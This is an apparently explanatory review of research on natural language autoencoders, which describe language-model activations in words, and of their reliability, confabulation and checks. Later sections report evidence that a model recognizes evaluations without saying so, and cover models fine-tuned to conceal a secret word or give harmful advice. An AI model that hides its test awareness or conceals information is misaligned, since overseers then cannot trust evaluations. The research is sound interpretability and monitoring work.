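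This distance is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for perpendicular vectors. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce it. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to a closer match more likely. Neither step compares the description with the input text or with descriptions of other activations.

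An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation vector as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation, a stage they call a warm start. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its initial writing. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

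The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Retrieval as an extended shuffle

Retrieval extends the shuffled-example control by comparing each matched pair directly with the mismatched ones. The reconstructor turns a description into a vector, and the researcher computes that vector's cosine similarity with all *N* activations in a pool. The description succeeds if its own activation is the closest, which would happen by chance 1 time in *N*. The test doesn't require correct answers or a judge. It is also stricter than comparing average scores, because a description fails if even one other activation is closer to its vector.

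*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) describes an independently developed method for Qwen3-8B that closely resembles an NLA. In a pool of 1,000 activations, the one being described ranked first for 95.7% of the descriptions and in the top five for 99.1%, compared with 0.1% and 0.5% by chance. Chalnev comments that this mostly confirms that the training cycle works, not that the descriptions are good.

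Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes little information, since ten independent yes-or-no facts can distinguish 1,024 cases. Chalnev's descriptions can be 128 tokens long, so much of a description could be wrong without affecting the result. The difficulty also depends on the pool. A description that gives only the topic may be enough if the 1,000 texts cover different subjects, but not if they are all about basketball players.

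Chalnev also tested whether the descriptions contained particular facts. GPT-5 read each description and answered a question about the original text, while a linear probe predicted the answer from the activation. The table gives accuracy in percent for activations at the last token.

| Question | Linear probe | GPT-5 reading the description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5 | 72.5 |
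| What is the person's gender? | 81.0 | 61.3 |
| Is the text about sport? | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Which language is it? | 99.5 | 50.7 |

The comparison favours the probes, which had labelled examples to learn from, but it does show that the descriptions left out information that was easy to read from the activations. Chalnev suspected that the language score was at chance because the decoder had been trained only on English, and a version trained on several languages reached 78.5%.

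For arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, such as "4 * 7 =", none of 50 descriptions contained the exact answer, and most gave numbers such as 5, 10, 12 or 15. A probe on the same activations always got the first digit right. Unlike the MATS researchers' similar test, this one gives some evidence that the activations contained part of the answer. However, the probe may have memorized some answers, because there are few problems this small.

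### How a false description can find its activation

Here is an invented case. Suppose an athlete's activation is the sum of a name direction with strength 3 and a sport direction with strength 1, and that all these directions are perpendicular. LeBron James's activation is then 3 × James + 1 × basketball, with a squared length of 10. The verbalizer writes "LeBron James, a tennis player", and the reconstructor outputs 3 × James + 1 × tennis. The cosine similarities are:

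- with James's activation, (3 × 3)/10 = 0.9
- with the activation of a real tennis player, (1 × 1)/10 = 0.1
- with the activation of anyone else, 0.

If an NLA described the activations for 100 athletes with the right names but the wrong sports, every description would still pick out its own activation. Naming the right sports would raise the similarity from 0.9 to 1, so training rewards it, but it wouldn't improve retrieval.

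Here the name helps identify the activation, and a topic or a copied phrase can do the same. When Qwen3-8B read about Alice giving apples to Bob, Chalnev's decoder described Sarah giving away marbles, which keeps the structure of the story but changes the details. Copied text identifies an activation particularly well because the reconstructor is a copy of the target model, so the same words put it in a similar state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their NLAs quote some sentences from the input, but a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a longer text in full.

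The two models could also develop a private code. To test for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the exact wording can't matter very much. These tests wouldn't catch a code that uses ordinary words with the wrong meanings. If the verbalizer always wrote "tennis" for basketball players and "basketball" for tennis players, the reconstructor would learn the swap, and a French translation would preserve it.

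*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) shows that something close to this can happen. For one NLA's warm start, the researchers asked Claude for bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, citing their study, reports that this NLA finished with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with a normal warm start. A judge found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one, so good reconstruction evidently doesn't require plausible descriptions.

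### How much do NLAs invent?

Researchers use the term "confabulation" for invented content in a description. To measure it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input text from an NLA's descriptions and check them. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details. For example, when the input was a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a relevant source that the passage never mentions. True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that repeat across descriptions and check their findings with other methods.

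They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. The pattern was too noisy to identify individual false claims. These averages suggest that training should gradually favour true claims, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

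In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and had a judge compare each claim with the source text. As reconstruction improved, the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support rose, and the writing got worse. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models, this share was between 76% and 93%.

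At the same time, the descriptions became more informative. Lek and colleagues tested this with a demanding version of the shuffled-example control, in which the borrowed description came from a very similar text with a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" Before reconstruction training, a judge typically gave the correct answer about two to three times as much probability with the activation's own description as with the borrowed one. Within a few hundred training steps, the ratio rose to between about 3 and 11. Part of that rise could have come from the borrowed descriptions becoming more misleading, so they also had the judge answer with no description.

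One of their examples shows that a description can be both informative and false. The source text gives a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description makes clear that the passage is about someone's real name, but it gives three names, all of them wrong.

For the confabulation figures, the judge compared claims only with the text before the activation. A correct claim about something the target model had inferred or planned could therefore count as unsupported if the text didn't mention it. The figures show that NLAs are unreliable about the text, but they don't measure how often NLAs are wrong about the model.

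### Changing a single claim

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï tested whether reconstruction can distinguish a true description from one with a single false claim. The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and one activation from each conversation. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and the test selected the description whose vector was closer to the real activation.

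| Competing description | How often the original won |
|---|---|
| Description of another conversation's activation | 100% |
| Original with one claim changed | 60.2% |
| Original with one word replaced mechanically | 48.0–50.9% |

The original description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against versions of itself with one changed claim, it did little better than chance, and the 95% confidence interval (47.1% to 72.8%) includes 50%. One of these versions replaced "trademark" with "copyright" and kept the other eight claims. Descriptions with a changed claim still retrieved the right activation out of 40 in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

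The changes in angle help explain this. Changing one claim increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one by an average of 0.06 degrees, while using another conversation's description instead increased it by 23.86 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. A true paraphrase therefore scored worse than a false description that kept nearly all the original wording.

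Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original description was true. This assumption is doubtful because Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims in the released Qwen2.5-7B descriptions were contradicted or unsupported. If the original claim was false, changing it gives two false descriptions, which no test of truth could distinguish. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well reconstruction detects false claims. The experiment also used only one NLA, and the changed claims were all about the conversation, so they can be checked by reading it.

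As a remedy, Denamganaï proposes training NLAs to prefer true descriptions over closely matched false ones. This would first require descriptions known to be true, which are difficult to get for anything that can't be determined from the text.

### A different reward: Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs no labels. They point out that the reconstructor in ordinary reconstruction outputs a single vector, so useful information can go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than it would be without the description. The expected squared distance is 2 in both cases.

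Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, *aₜh* + *bₜε*, where *ε* is random noise and *aₜ* and *bₜ* set its strength. The reconstructor uses the description to help remove the noise. If the activation points right and the noisy copy falls between right and up, the description "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose right. The verbalizer's reward adds up how well the noise removal works over many noise levels, so a description can earn reward for narrowing the possibilities even when their average stays the same.

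The table compares the two kinds of training. The behaviour score measures how well a judge could predict from the description whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Target model | Training | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Accuracy on facts about the text | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 83.7% | 79.7% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 72.9% |
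| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 77.8% | 84.2% | 82.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 81.3% | 77.5% | 73.6% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 69.6% |

Flow-NLA reduced the rate of unsupported claims by 8 to 17 percentage points and kept nearly all of the useful information, though most claims were still unsupported. The rate stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so Flow-NLA mainly prevented new confabulation and left much of the existing confabulation in place. The warm start may encourage confabulation because it trains the verbalizer to reproduce detailed summaries of a text from a single activation, which may not contain all the details.

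The example of the four directions also doesn't explain why false claims should become rarer. Flow-NLA still rewards whatever helps predict the activation, and Lek and colleagues treat its effect on confabulation as an experimental finding. They caution that differences in how they ran the models may account for part of the effect.

### Claims about what the model is doing

Researchers mostly want NLAs to describe the target model's processing, which is harder to check than the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a conceptual argument about such descriptions, without experiments. They imagine a description in which the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the softening of bad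 news with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt vector.

Šekrst and Geld apply this to the evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 recognizes tests without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 4% of transcripts from real use of Claude Code. When they made the test prompts more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations they tried. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model differs between tests and real use, but argue that it could be a representation of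 artificial wording or benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being tested.

They recommend checking such claims by intervention, using a method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already tried. The researcher edits one claim in the description, passes the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and adds the difference between the two vectors to the target model's activation. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, and adding the resulting vector changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

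That vector might have just made the word "mouse" more likely. A second test avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd numbers much more common, although the edit didn't mention them. This is good evidence that the activation carried information about the reward and that the model used it. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might still represent the instructions rather than a belief, since steering could change the answer in either case.

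### Descriptions of activation differences

Blasi Núñez and colleagues got more encouraging results when they gave NLAs vectors unlike any they had seen in training. For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the NLA's description contained "queen". Over 30,176 analogies and four target models, 80–87% of descriptions contained the fourth word, and almost none contained the subtracted word.

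The activation for "woman" might suggest "queen" by itself, so they also had the NLA describe that activation alone. In the analogies where those descriptions never contained the fourth word, 77–82% of the descriptions of the combined vector still did. This control doesn't test whether "king" alone would have been enough. That is less likely, though, because descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words contained the fourth word even more often.

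They then subtracted the original model's activations from those of fine-tuned copies that concealed a secret word. The NLAs recovered the word for most copies, and further training on activation differences improved the results for held-out copies. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, where both models had read the same standard text, so text inversion can't explain the result.

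These results are compatible with the high rates of confabulation. A secret word that affects many activations is more like a theme than a detail. The scoring also checks only for the secret word, so the rest of a successful description could be invented.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to give harmful advice. The NLAs identified the effects of this fine-tuning better than a baseline without access to the models' activations, but not as well as the best existing methods for comparing models.
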